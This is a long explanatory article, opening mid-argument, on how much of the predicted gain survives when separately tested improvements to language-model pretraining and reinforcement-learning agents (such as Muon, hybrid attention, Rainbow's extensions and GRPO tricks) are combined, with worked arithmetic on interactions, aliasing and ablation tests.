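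The explanation is plausible, but the figures behind it are inconsistent. A 42-point loss on one benchmark lowers the average of 12 by 3.5 points. The paper reports losses of 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11, which would lower the average by at most another 7.3. The total drop would then be at most 10.8 points, not 16, so at least some of these figures are wrong.

### The check at 3 billion parameters

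Zhao and colleagues then tested 12 of the 19 changes against the baseline at 3 billion parameters, with the same settings. Training diverged with three of the changes, meaning that the calculations ran out of control until the run broke down. One of the three was HybridNorm, which failed with all three seeds the team tried, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000.

They blame a known weakness of "post-norm" designs, which rescale signals after adding each sublayer's output instead of before the sublayer. Signals in these designs can grow with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers while the smaller one had 24. Three failures in the same narrow window rule out an unlucky seed, but they don't show that depth was the cause, because the larger model was also wider.

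On the strictest reading, one of the 19 improvements survives both tests. But the five remaining improvements all beat the baseline again at 3 billion parameters, by 0.9 to 1.4 points, which is more than any of them except Softpick had gained on the smaller model. QK-Norm, which had failed the Bonferroni correction, now had the largest gain of the five, and Softpick dropped from first place to fourth. All five comparisons use the same baseline run, so an unusually low baseline score would have inflated all five gains. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the original gains were noise.

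### Which version did they test?

The 2021 team asked inventors to check its code. Zhao and colleagues describe each implementation in an appendix, so readers can compare their versions with the original papers. Several of the most striking results are for altered versions of the methods. The inventors' papers predate the audit but already address some of its findings.

Sigmoid Attention is the clearest case. In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, a paper from Apple, Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024) calculate each weight as σ(x − log n), where x is the relevance score, n is the length of the text, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The audit by Zhao and colleagues used σ(x + b)/n, with an adjustable b that starts at zero. The two formulas give similarly small weights to a typical token, but Apple's can give an important token a weight close to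 1. In the audit's version, no weight can exceed 1/n, or about 0.001 for a text of 1,024 tokens. The inability to concentrate on one token may therefore be a limitation of the audit's variant and not of the published method.

Ramapuram and colleagues had reported that dividing by n worked poorly without a suitable starting value for b. With their recipe, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 49.5% on a set of benchmarks, against 49.4% for softmax. At 7 billion parameters, with a rescaling step added to both models, their method scored 59.6% and softmax 59.0%. The method does need these adjustments, since on longer texts the 1-billion-parameter model trailed softmax by a point until the team added the rescaling step.

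Dividing by n might also explain why accuracy collapsed while loss stayed close to normal. The team trained its models and measured their loss on texts of 1,024 tokens, but most benchmark questions are shorter. If the code sets n to the length of each input, the attention signal would be stronger during the benchmarks than in training. SSMax, the other method whose accuracy fell much further than expected from its loss, also has n in its formula. This explanation is conjecture, but rerunning the benchmarks with n fixed at 1,024 would test it.

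The audit's version of HybridNorm also differs from the original. *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines post-norm in one half of each layer with a rescaling of three separate signals inside the attention step. The audit leaves out the rescaling, so its version corresponds to a weaker variant that the inventors also tested. The omission could affect stability, because a version that rescaled only two of the three signals diverged in one of the inventors' tests. The full method trained without trouble in a model that had 29 layers, one more than the audit's larger model, but only 543 million parameters. It is therefore too early to say that HybridNorm fails at 3 billion parameters.

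Some of the audit's differences from the published methods count against the methods that lost, but another may have accidentally improved Softpick, its clearest winner. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) calculates the weight as max(eˣ − 1, 0), divided by the sum of |eˣ − 1| over all tokens. In the audit, Zhao and colleagues instead subtract 1/n from the ordinary softmax weight and replace negative results with zero. The published version matched softmax at 340 million parameters but did worse at 1.8 billion, where its training loss was 0.12 higher and its LAMBADA accuracy was 44%, compared with 49% for softmax. Zuhri and colleagues found that about a fifth of the larger model's attention units had stopped contributing.

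AttnRes raised loss by 0.33 in Zhao and colleagues' test, but a third party, Yandex, got better results with a version that groups layers into blocks. In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, this version lowered loss by about 0.017 and raised scores on a school-math benchmark by 4.9 points. Yandex then built it into its 80-billion-parameter model. Yandex's models were larger than those in Zhao and colleagues' test, were of a different type, and used another optimizer. Any of these differences could explain the contrast.

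A detail of the formula could too. As *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the method, each layer scores the earlier layers and turns the scores directly into weights. The adjustable part of the score starts at zero. Zhao and colleagues start it at small random values, which hardly matters because the weights begin almost equal either way. But they also divide every score by the square root of the model's width, about 45. At the same learning rate, the weights would then take far longer to diverge.

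### Should each method get its own settings?

The main objection to both audits is that a fixed recipe favours the baseline. Researchers developed the standard settings alongside standard designs, and a new method may need a different learning rate or different starting values to perform at its best.

Zhuo and colleagues trained the standard design and HybridNorm with three common ways of choosing the starting parameters. The standard design was slightly better at predicting held-out text with the first method, and HybridNorm was better with the third. The result of an audit that used a single method for both designs would therefore depend on whether it used the first or the third. When each design used the method that suited it best, HybridNorm was better.

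Narang and colleagues answered the objection by arguing that a truly useful improvement should be "reasonably hyperparameter-agnostic", meaning that it should work without special settings. They added that if settings were the main problem, the ones used would have suited at least a few methods by chance, but very few methods had helped. Zhao and colleagues say that tuning each method would bring back the confound they wanted to remove, since a new method would again get tuning effort that the baseline did not. They point out that QK-Norm and Softpick worked without such tuning. They accept that their design disadvantages some methods, and that those which diverged might train well with other settings.

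Both sides have a point. An audit with fixed settings shows whether a change helps when added to an existing recipe, but not whether the idea would be valuable after proper development. Giving every method and the baseline an equal tuning budget would be fairer, but it would take a lot of computation. Each of Zhao and colleagues' smaller runs took about 16 hours on eight chips, and trying ten settings for each of 19 changes would take 190 runs. The fixed-recipe result is still useful to a team that wants to combine many changes, because a model has only one set of starting values and can't accommodate two changes that need different ones.

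### Failing to transfer and failing to combine

These audits mostly test changes one at a time, so they are evidence about whether each gain transfers. They support the measurement view when the predicted total comes from other people's papers, but they can't explain a shortfall like Thomas's, where each change had already lowered loss on the same baseline in the same code.

When a published improvement fails in a new codebase, it can be hard to tell why. The new codebase usually has a different baseline that already contains other improvements, so the change may fail because its original gain was false or because something in the baseline already provides the same benefit.

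Narang and colleagues separated these possibilities by repeating nearly the whole audit on an older type of baseline, which learns a separate code for each position in the text. Their main baseline used relative attention, which works with the distances between tokens and by itself lowered final loss by 0.027. Of the 15 variants that beat the main baseline, 12 also beat the older one, including all eight with gains above 0.02. SwiGLU lowered loss by 0.059 on the older baseline and by 0.049 on the main one, so SwiGLU and relative attention together gave 88% of the sum of their separate gains.

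One variant of a method called the Synthesizer helped only on the older baseline. This variant adds a second learned pattern to ordinary attention. It lowered final loss by 0.033 on the older baseline but raised it by 0.002 on the main one. Averaged over five shorter runs, it lowered loss by 0.045 on the older baseline and raised it by 0.009 on the main one. A team that tested only on the main baseline would have concluded that the change doesn't transfer. The two sets of results together show that the gain was real and that relative attention cancelled it, perhaps because both changes help the model keep track of where tokens are.

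## What remains when working changes to language-model training are combined

The Synthesizer helped one baseline and not another in the same codebase, so even a real gain can depend on what else is in the recipe. Several teams have tested for this dependence by trying changes separately and then together in one codebase. The combined changes kept between 6% and 96% of the gain predicted from the separate tests. Part of that range comes from real differences between the changes, and part from how the teams measured the gains.

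### A joint test on very small models

Gundlach and colleagues, who found a combined gain of 7.9 times where separate tests had predicted 21.7, compared three models. The oldest was a single-layer LSTM. Their "Retro" transformer resembled the original 2017 design. Their "Modern" transformer updated it in four ways: a gated formula inside each layer (SwiGLU), a different type and position of rescaling step, a rotary encoding of token positions, and a newer learning-rate schedule.

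They measured the separate gains on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, using about 20 tokens of web text for each parameter. They compared how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that every ablated version could reach. At that loss, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200. Moving the rescaling step reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.87, the rotary encoding by 1.44 and SwiGLU by 1.17, while the choice of schedule made a difference of less than 5%. Together, these four changes had a predicted gain of 3.55 but a measured gain of 1.33.

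The rest of the predicted 21.7 comes from the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer. That step contributes a factor of about 6.1 to the prediction (21.7 / 3.55) and 5.9 to the measured gain (7.9 / 1.33). The two factors should be close, because the step is a single comparison between two models, with nothing to combine. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore comes from the four smaller changes, which retained only 22% of their predicted gain on a log scale. The overall figure of 67% is higher because it also includes the step to the transformer.

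Even the 22% is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, whereas the separate tests used one size. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues compare individual training curves instead and get 2.7 for the four changes and 5.9 for the whole improvement over the LSTM. The four changes would then retain 78%. The step from the LSTM would shrink to about 2.2, which lowers the overall prediction to 7.8 and raises the share retained to 87%. Individual curves seem a fairer match for tests at a single size, so the shortfall is probably smaller than in the headline figures. It also comes from removal tests, which suggests that the parts depend on one another rather than interfere.

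The experiment's small scale also limits the result, since Thomas's hobby model was about 45 times larger. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the benefit of rotary encoding to vary with length. They tried at least three learning rates for each ablation but warn that better settings could still narrow the gaps they measured. The result also depends on the loss threshold, since the LSTM's disadvantage grows from 7.9 to 29 at a lower loss.

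*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by contrast, tested three changes together and found that their gains nearly multiplied. On a compact model, layer normalization (an early form of the rescaling step) gained a factor of 1.84, rotary position encoding 1.87, and FlashAttention, a faster way to run the attention calculation, 1.06. The product of these is 3.65, and the three together gained 3.48, which is 96% of the product on a log scale. On the full-size model the product was 1.92 and the measured gain 1.80, or 90%. Rescaling and position encoding were also among the four changes that fell well short when combined in the test by Gundlach and colleagues, so the kinds of change involved can't by themselves explain the difference between the two results.

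### Testing five changes with sixteen recipes

The most thorough way to find interactions is to test every combination, which statisticians call a full factorial experiment. For five changes, that means training 32 recipes, which Thomas ruled out as too expensive. Sengupta, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, used a fractional factorial design, which tests only a balanced selection of the combinations. Sengupta trained each of these recipes with two seeds.

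The selection consists of the 16 recipes with an odd number of changes on: five with one change, ten with three, and one with all five. Each change is on in eight recipes and off in the other eight. Each of the other four changes is on in half of each group, so its average effect cancels when the groups are compared. The difference between the two group averages is the *main effect* of the change.

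All 32 runs contribute to every estimate, so with seed noise of 0.0036 nats, each main effect has a standard error of about 0.0013. If Sengupta had instead divided the runs among the baseline and the five single changes, each recipe would have had about five runs and the standard error would have been about 0.0022. Sengupta also couldn't have estimated any interactions.

Each model had about 51 million active parameters (those used for any one token) and was trained on 300 million tokens.

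| Change | What it does | Main effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Splits part of most layers into 32 small sub-networks, of which each token uses three, plus one that all tokens share | −0.0983 |
| Muon | Updates whole matrices of parameters together, where the standard optimizer treats each number separately | −0.0506 |
| Hybrid attention | Replaces attention in six of the eight layers with Gated DeltaNet, a running memory of fixed size | −0.0365 |
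| Extra normalization | Rescales the output of each sublayer as well as its input | −0.0194 |
| Attention gate | Lets the model turn down the output of attention, at the cost of narrower layers elsewhere | +0.0018 |

After allowing for the number of comparisons, Sengupta counts an effect as distinguishable from noise if it exceeds 0.0043. The effects of the first four changes are well above this threshold, but the gate's effect doesn't exceed it.

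Each of these effects includes everything else that changed with the component. Adding the experts raises the total number of parameters from 51 million to 161 million, so some of their benefit may come from the added capacity. Sengupta tuned one learning rate for each optimizer but did not tune the architectures separately, so the effect of switching to Muon includes the effect of its own learning rate.

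### Muon and the hybrid layers

Muon lowers loss by 0.0506 on average, but by less in the recipes with hybrid attention. Sengupta's figure for this pair is +0.0122, which is half the difference between Muon's effect with the hybrid layers and its effect without them. Recovering the two effects takes one addition and one subtraction:

- without hybrid attention, Muon lowers loss by 0.0506 + 0.0122 = 0.063;
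- with hybrid attention, it lowers loss by 0.0506 − 0.0122 = 0.038.

The interaction is the full difference, about +0.024. By the same arithmetic, the hybrid layers give a benefit of 0.049 without Muon and 0.024 with it. The two stand-alone benefits add up to 0.112, but the combined gain is 0.087, or 78% of that sum.

Six of the ten pairs have interactions too large to dismiss as noise. Muon clashes with the hybrid layers and with the gate. In the other four pairs, the changes help each other. The experts work better alongside Muon, extra normalization or the gate, and the gate works better with extra normalization.

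The interactions are small, but they appeared again when Sengupta repeated the runs with a second seed. Across the ten pairs, the two seeds' estimates have a correlation of 0.94. The interactions would have been easy to miss without the repeats. Sengupta's first analysis used one seed and a standard method that infers the noise from the spread of the effects themselves, assuming most effects are close to zero. That method estimated the noise at about 0.020 nats per run, nearly six times too high, and only the effects of experts, Muon and the hybrid layers stood out. This fits poorly with the measurement view, because more careful measurement revealed interactions here instead of making them disappear.

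### What half an experiment can't separate

The calculation for Muon assumes that the experiment isolates Muon and hybrid attention from the other changes, which a half-sized experiment can't fully do. Every recipe has an odd number of changes on. If Muon and hybrid attention are both on or both off, one or three of the remaining changes (experts, extra normalization and the gate) must therefore be on. If only one of them is on, none or two of the remaining changes are on.

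The comparison that measures the Muon–hybrid interaction therefore also compares recipes with an odd number of the other three changes to recipes with an even number. Any joint effect of those three that their pairs don't account for is included in the same figure of 0.0122. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. In this design, every pair's interaction is aliased with the joint effect of the other three changes, and every main effect with the joint effect of the other four. Running more seeds doesn't help, because it repeats the same 16 recipes. Separating the two explanations would require running some of the 16 recipes that Sengupta left out.

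The usual remedy is to assume that interactions among three or more changes are small. If they are, Muon's benefit really does fall from 0.063 to 0.038, but the attention gate gives some reason to doubt that they are.

### Why the gate helped alone but not on average

When Sengupta added the gate to the baseline with all the other changes off, loss fell by 0.019, about as much as extra normalization achieved on average. Across the 16 recipes, however, the gate had no benefit on average. The pairwise figures suggest that this is because its effects in different recipes canceled out. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the gate lowers loss by about 0.017 in recipes with experts but without Muon, and raises it by about 0.020 in recipes with Muon but without experts. The gate might have helped more often if Sengupta had not narrowed other layers to compensate for it.

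But the pairwise effects don't explain why the gate helped on its own. With every other change off, the gate's main effect and its four pairwise effects predict that it should raise loss by about 0.001. The measured result differs from that by 0.020, nearly four times the standard error expected from seed noise. Either the baseline run came out unusually badly (Sengupta gives this comparison for one seed only), or some interactions involve three or more changes. The simple reading of the Muon result assumes that such interactions are negligible. That reading could still be right if the discrepancy is the sum of many tiny effects, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution. Sengupta doesn't identify which of the other changes reduces the gate's benefit.

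The overall measure of how well the five changes combine depends on the same baseline run. The published effects describe the 16 recipes exactly, so each recipe's loss can be calculated from them. For the first seed, the separate gains over the baseline are about 0.088 for experts, 0.082 for Muon, 0.075 for hybrid attention, 0.024 for extra normalization and 0.019 for the gate, which add up to 0.288. All five together lowered loss by 0.219, or 76% of that total.

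As in Thomas's series, an unlucky baseline would exaggerate the shortfall. If the baseline run's loss was 0.01 too high, the share retained rises to about 88%. If its true loss is what the pairwise effects predict, the share is 105% and there is no shortfall. Sengupta's conclusion that the large gains "mostly combine" fits that whole range. The recipe with all five changes also had the lowest loss of the 16 with both seeds.

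### Two adjustments to attention

Zhao and colleagues included a few combinations in their audit, which measured average benchmark accuracy. For one of them, QK-Norm with Selective Attention, they also tested both parts separately at two model sizes.

| Recipe | Gain at 1.2 billion parameters (points) | Gain at 3 billion parameters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Attention | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| QK-Norm | 0.53 | 1.39 |
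| Both | 0.23 | 1.18 |
| Sum of the separate gains | 0.98 | 2.46 |
| Share retained | 23% | 48% |

The seed noise was 0.21 points, so at the smaller size the pair's gain is barely larger than the typical variation between runs of the same recipe. The shortfall of 0.75 points is calculated from several runs and combines their noise. If all the recipes vary as much as the baseline, the shortfall's standard error is about 0.38 points, which makes the result borderline. At 3 billion parameters the shortfall is 1.28 points, about three standard errors if the noise is no greater there. Together, the two results make it fairly likely that the gains overlap.

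Adding Selective Attention to QK-Norm scored below QK-Norm alone at both sizes, by 0.30 and 0.21 points, but two single runs can easily differ by that much, so these results don't establish that the addition does harm. Zhao and colleagues describe Selective Attention by itself as reducing the attention scores before softmax turns them into weights, but in the combined recipe they describe it as acting on the weights afterwards. If both descriptions are accurate, the pair contained a different version of the method from the one tested alone.

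Another combination paired QK-Norm with GeGLU, a close relative of the baseline's SwiGLU. GeGLU alone gained 0.05 points and QK-Norm alone gained 0.53, but the pair gained only 0.34. At 3 billion parameters, the pair had the largest gain of any recipe, 1.69 points compared with 1.39 for QK-Norm alone, although the team didn't test GeGLU alone at that size. Adding up gains this small provides little evidence about how changes combine.

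### Changes to the training task

The largest interactions come from *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, a June 2026 study of training when text is scarce. It trained models with 150 million parameters repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens of text. With ordinary training, loss on new text reached its lowest point, 4.015, on the 16th pass, then rose as the model increasingly memorized the training text.

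The researchers tried to delay this by varying the task during training. Random replacement swaps 15% of the input tokens for random ones, but the model must still predict the original text. Offset prediction sometimes has the model predict a token up to five places ahead instead of the next one. Reversal presents half of the text from right to left. They always tested the models on ordinary text with ordinary next-token prediction.

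| Recipe | Lowest loss | Gain | Sum of separate gains | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.015 | | | |
| Random replacement | 3.841 | 0.174 | | |
| Offset prediction | 3.870 | 0.145 | | |
| Reversal | 3.910 | 0.105 | | |
| Replacement and offset | 3.995 | 0.020 | 0.319 | 6% |
| Reversal and offset | 3.841 | 0.174 | 0.250 | 70% |

Combining random replacement with offset prediction nearly eliminated the benefit of each. The interaction is +0.299 nats, about 12 times the size of the one between Muon and the hybrid layers. The researchers' explanation is that predicting a distant token depends on reliable nearby text, which random replacement damages.

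They describe reversal and offset prediction as synergistic because the pair beat either change alone, which is a weaker standard than additivity. The pair's gain was 0.076 below the sum of the separate gains, so the two changes interfere mildly by the definition used for Sengupta's pairs. A team choosing a recipe may care only that the second change still helps, but the missing 30% also matters for predicting progress.

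### Why the results differ

The table ranks the combinations by the share of the predicted gain that they retained.

| Combination | Predicted gain | Measured gain | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compact model | factor of 3.65 | factor of 3.48 | 96% |
| *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, full-size model | factor of 1.92 | factor of 1.80 | 90% |
| Sengupta, all five changes, first seed | 0.288 nats | 0.219 nats | 76% |
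| Augmentation study, reversal and offset | 0.250 nats | 0.174 nats | 70% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, LSTM to modern transformer | factor of 21.7 | factor of 7.9 | 67% |
| Zhao and colleagues, attention pair, 3 billion parameters | 2.46 points | 1.18 points | 48% |
| Zhao and colleagues, attention pair, 1.2 billion parameters | 0.98 points | 0.23 points | 23% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, four changes only | factor of 3.55 | factor of 1.33 | 22% |
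| Augmentation study, replacement and offset | 0.319 nats | 0.020 nats | 6% |

The number of changes combined explains little of the difference in how much improvement remains. Five changes can interfere with each other in more ways than two can, yet Sengupta's five retained far more of their improvement than the two attention changes did.

The kind of change seems to matter more. QK-Norm and Selective Attention both alter how attention scores tokens, and all three changes to the training task counter the same tendency to memorize. Sengupta's changes mostly act on different parts of the recipe. This is only a rough guide, because Muon is an optimizer and the hybrid layers are architecture, yet they clashed more than any other pair of Sengupta's changes.

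Whether two changes combine can depend on the baseline. *OmniOpt* (2026), a survey and benchmark of optimizers, tested two refinements to Muon on several architectures. Their benefits partly added up on a standard transformer, but not on a model built from Gated DeltaNet, the memory mechanism in Sengupta's hybrid. On that model, one refinement lowered perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from 24.26 to 24.02, the other lowered it to 24.12, and both together lowered it only to 24.12. In loss, these are gains of 0.010, 0.006 and 0.006. Gains that small may be partly noise, but the contrast between the architectures fits Sengupta's finding that Muon helps less when Gated DeltaNet layers are present.

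Some of the clearest evidence for retuning comes from the augmentation study, which varied the strength of one change. Replacing 15% of tokens worked better than replacing 5% when it was the only change, with a loss of 3.841 against 3.912. When reversal and offset prediction were added, replacing 5% worked better, with a loss of 3.805 against 3.879, and 3.805 was the lowest loss in that set of runs. The three changes together retained 59% of their predicted gain at the weaker setting and 32% at the stronger one. A team that kept the best setting from the separate test would have chosen the worse recipe, and might have blamed the combination rather than the setting.

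The learning rate had a similar effect. The losses above come from runs at a constant rate. When the researchers finished the runs by gradually lowering it, the loss of the pair that had interfered so badly fell from 3.995 to 3.909, and its share retained rose from 6% to 30%. The other recipes' losses changed by at most 0.017. So some of the worst interference in the table came from stopping early. Zhao and colleagues retuned nothing when they combined changes, so their attention pair may also have lost gains that retuning could recover.

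The share of the gains retained depends on how they are measured. Converting Sengupta's losses to a log scale, with the same illustrative irreducible loss of 1.9, raises the share from 76% to 79%. Switching from loss to benchmark accuracy can change the conclusion. After the final lowering of the learning rate, reversal and offset prediction together retained 81% of their predicted reduction in loss. On a set of five benchmarks, reversal alone had raised average accuracy by 1.5 points and offset prediction by 2.3, but the pair raised it by only 1.1, which is 29% of the sum and less than either change achieved alone. The researchers treat accuracy at this model size as too noisy to rank recipes, so the pair may not actually be worse than either change alone. Still, the evidence for the study's best example of synergy comes only from loss.

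## Combining improvements in reinforcement learning

Researchers who build game-playing programs tested whether separately published improvements work together years before most of the language-model studies above. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. DQN, an agent that DeepMind introduced in 2013, learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Its neural network estimates the total future reward that each possible action would bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. To improve the estimates, DQN remembers its last million moves, draws some at random, and pushes its estimate for each one towards

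r + γ max q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed the move, s′ is the new situation, q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ there, and γ is 0.99, which makes later rewards count slightly less.

### Six repairs to one agent

By 2017 researchers had published many extensions of DQN. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six of them into one agent. They chose the six to address different weaknesses, and included only one of the many methods for encouraging exploration.

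- *Double Q-learning* corrects overestimates. If four actions are each worth 10 and the network's estimates are 8, 9, 11 and 12, the formula above uses the 12. Double Q-learning chooses the action with one copy of the network and estimates its value with another.
- *Prioritized replay* revisits some remembered moves more often than others, favouring those whose results the network predicted badly.
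- *Dueling networks* estimate how good a situation is separately from how much better each action is than the average.
- *Multi-step learning* counts the actual rewards from several moves before relying on an estimate, so a reward affects the estimates for earlier moves sooner.
- *Distributional learning* predicts the probabilities of different future totals, where DQN predicts only their average.
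- *Noisy networks* replace DQN's occasional random moves with adjustable randomness inside the network, which the agent can learn to turn down.

Several of these needed changes to work together. Prioritized replay normally ranks moves by the error in a predicted average, but Rainbow predicts a distribution, so Hessel and colleagues ranked moves by the mismatch between distributions. They did the dueling calculation separately for each of the 51 reward totals in the distribution, and derived a multi-step version of the distributional target. They also cut DQN's learning rate to a quarter and let the agent start learning after 80,000 frames of play instead of 200,000. They had too many settings to search every combination, so they tuned the most sensitive ones by hand.

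Rainbow's median score across 57 Atari games was 223%, compared with 79% for DQN, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human expert scores 100%. Rainbow also matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames, while a full training run took 200 million. Running times differed by less than 20% between the variants, so the compute-equivalent gain was very roughly 30.

| Component | Median score when added to DQN | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
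|---|---|---|
| Multi-step learning | Not tested alone | Large drop |
| Prioritized replay | 140% (with double Q-learning) | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | 164% | Falls behind after 40 million frames |
| Noisy networks | 118% | Lower median, though some games improve |
| Dueling networks | 151% (with double Q-learning) | No significant change in the median |
| Double Q-learning | 117% | Little change in the median |

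Rainbow scored 59 points higher than the best single extension, so the improvements did combine, but only partly. The five known gains sum to 219 points, counting prioritized replay and dueling networks by what each added to double Q-learning. Rainbow gained 144 points, or 66% of that sum. In a second test, which started games from positions that human experts had reached, the corresponding figure is 54%. Both percentages would be lower if a separate gain for multi-step learning were available to include. Both are rough, because medians over many games needn't add up even when the scores in each game do, and some of the single-extension scores come from other papers.

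### What Rainbow could do without

Double Q-learning raised DQN's median score by 38 points, yet Rainbow did about as well without it. To find out why, Hessel and colleagues compared the agents' predictions with the rewards they collected. Rainbow can predict only totals between −10 and +10, but actual totals were often above 10, so it tended to underestimate them. They suggest that this limit offset the overestimates that double Q-learning would otherwise have corrected, and that double Q-learning might matter again if the range were wider.

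Dueling networks had added 34 points to an agent with double Q-learning, but removing them from Rainbow also made no significant difference to the median. In individual games, dueling seemed to help where the agent already played better than a human, and to hurt in some where it played worse. Hessel and colleagues conclude that all but one of the components gave clear benefits, which is odd because the median suggests that two did not.

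### Why adding and removing give different answers

An addition test shows whether a change improves the old baseline, while a removal test shows whether the finished system performs worse without it. Suppose an agent scores 100 and overestimates the value of its actions. Adding either double Q-learning or a cap on the estimates corrects this and raises the score to 130. Using both still gives 130, because the second change has no overestimation left to correct.

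Each change adds 30 points in an addition test, but taking out either one in a removal test loses nothing, because the other still provides the full 30 points. Someone who trusted the removal tests and deleted both would lose 30 points. The interaction is −30 points, and because higher scores are better, the negative sign here means that the changes overlap.

If two changes work only as a pair, adding either one alone doesn't help, but removing either one from the pair eliminates the benefit. Hessel and colleagues removed one component at a time from Rainbow, so their tests don't show whether it could lose both dueling networks and double Q-learning without performing worse.

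### Rainbow on smaller tasks

Testing more combinations on Atari would have taken a lot of computing time. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, estimate that testing one agent with five runs on each of the 57 games, at about five days per run, takes 34,200 hours on one graphics processor. Testing all 64 combinations of the six components this way would take over 2 million hours.

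They therefore repeated the addition and removal tests on four simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on five miniature Atari games. They agreed with Hessel and colleagues that the full combination was the best choice overall, but the value of each part varied by task. Distributional learning, which had the highest separate score on Atari, could make DQN worse when added alone, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped. But agents seemed to need it to do well on a simulated moon landing.

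With ten runs per agent on the control problems, the results were too noisy to interpret, so Obando-Ceron and Castro increased the number to 100. They could do this because the experiments were inexpensive, whereas few language-model studies have the budget for even ten runs.

Obando-Ceron and Castro also found a problem with the baseline. The original DQN used the RMSProp optimizer and the Huber loss, an error formula that gives less weight to extreme errors. When they used the newer Adam optimizer instead, plain squared error worked much better than the Huber loss on all the small tasks, and on some of them this modified DQN beat the full Rainbow agent. On 60 full-size Atari games, Adam with squared error was far better than the original pairing. The Huber loss still tended to be better with RMSProp, so it had been a sensible choice for the original DQN, but later researchers who kept it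 after changing the optimizer could overstate the value of their additions.

Munchausen reinforcement learning, a 2020 extension that changes the reward the agent learns from, had improved DQN on Atari. But Obando-Ceron and Castro could not get it to work with either double Q-learning or Rainbow's form of distributional learning, so they left both out of their combined version.

### Tricks for training language models

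Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models after the initial training on text. In a common version, the model attempts math problems, a program checks the answers, and the algorithm makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a popular algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has the model answer each question several times and scores each answer against the others:

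advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. If four of eight answers are correct, each correct answer is weighted +1 in training and each wrong answer is weighted −1. If seven are correct, the wrong answer is weighted −2.6, so it has a much stronger effect on training.

Researchers disagree about such details. Some divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of questions, and others advise against dividing at all. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested several of these tricks separately in one codebase. They used models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in both a base version and an "aligned" version that had already had further training. Most of the tricks helped only under certain conditions:

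- *Clip-higher* lets one update raise a token's probability by more than the usual limit. It improved the aligned models but did little for the base models, or made them worse.
- *Token-level loss* gives every token equal weight, so long answers count for more. It helped the base models, while giving every answer equal weight was usually better for the aligned ones.
- *Overlong filtering* ignores answers that the length limit cut off. It helped clearly with a limit of 8,000 tokens but much less with 20,000.

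Liu and colleagues then combined two techniques that had worked on base models: token-level loss, and a calculation that subtracts the group's mean but divides by the batch's standard deviation. This recipe, Lite PPO, beat GRPO and also DAPO, which combines five techniques. But DAPO includes clip-higher, which their own tests had found unhelpful for base models, so the result is weaker evidence against complex recipes than it seems. They also did not compare the combined gain with the gain from each technique alone, so the result can't show how much of each gain remained when the two were combined.

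In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what happens when tricks are added to a working recipe. Their simple recipe kept the same settings throughout and brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 54.9% on nine math benchmarks. A nine-stage recipe from other researchers had reached 53.1% with about twice the computation. When they added a penalty for very long answers, one of DAPO's techniques, accuracy on a 2024 math competition levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. When they also added a more lenient answer checker, it levelled off at 45%. They never tested the checker without the penalty, so the second five-point drop could come from the checker alone or from an interaction between the two.

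He, Qu and colleagues think the penalty made the model settle on short answers before it had explored enough. Their evidence is a fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. But a larger study by Meta and several universities found nearly identical entropy in two runs that performed very differently, so entropy may not explain the drop in performance.

Researchers are still trying to simplify these algorithms. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason? (2026)* looks for parts of GRPO that developers can simplify without losing performance on math. It proposes keeping the comparison within each group of answers and combining it with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm.

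### A recipe tested in both directions

The Meta study is the best modern counterpart to Rainbow. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) testing existing techniques, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time. To compare runs, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out math problems that the model solved:

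R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share solved after computation C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, M is the computation needed to get halfway there, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A technique can therefore raise the ceiling or help the model approach the same ceiling with less computation.

Two techniques raised the ceiling substantially when Khatri and colleagues added them to the baseline. The first was using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This fixed a mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that updates the model, which calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The updates depend on the ratio between these probabilities. The second technique, CISPO, replaced DAPO's loss formula with one that handles this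 ratio differently.

When Khatri and colleagues removed either technique from ScaleRL, the ceiling hardly changed. All the reduced recipes had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, the margin of error they estimated from three repeated runs. ScaleRL's own ceiling was 0.61, no higher than that of the baseline with only the precision fix.

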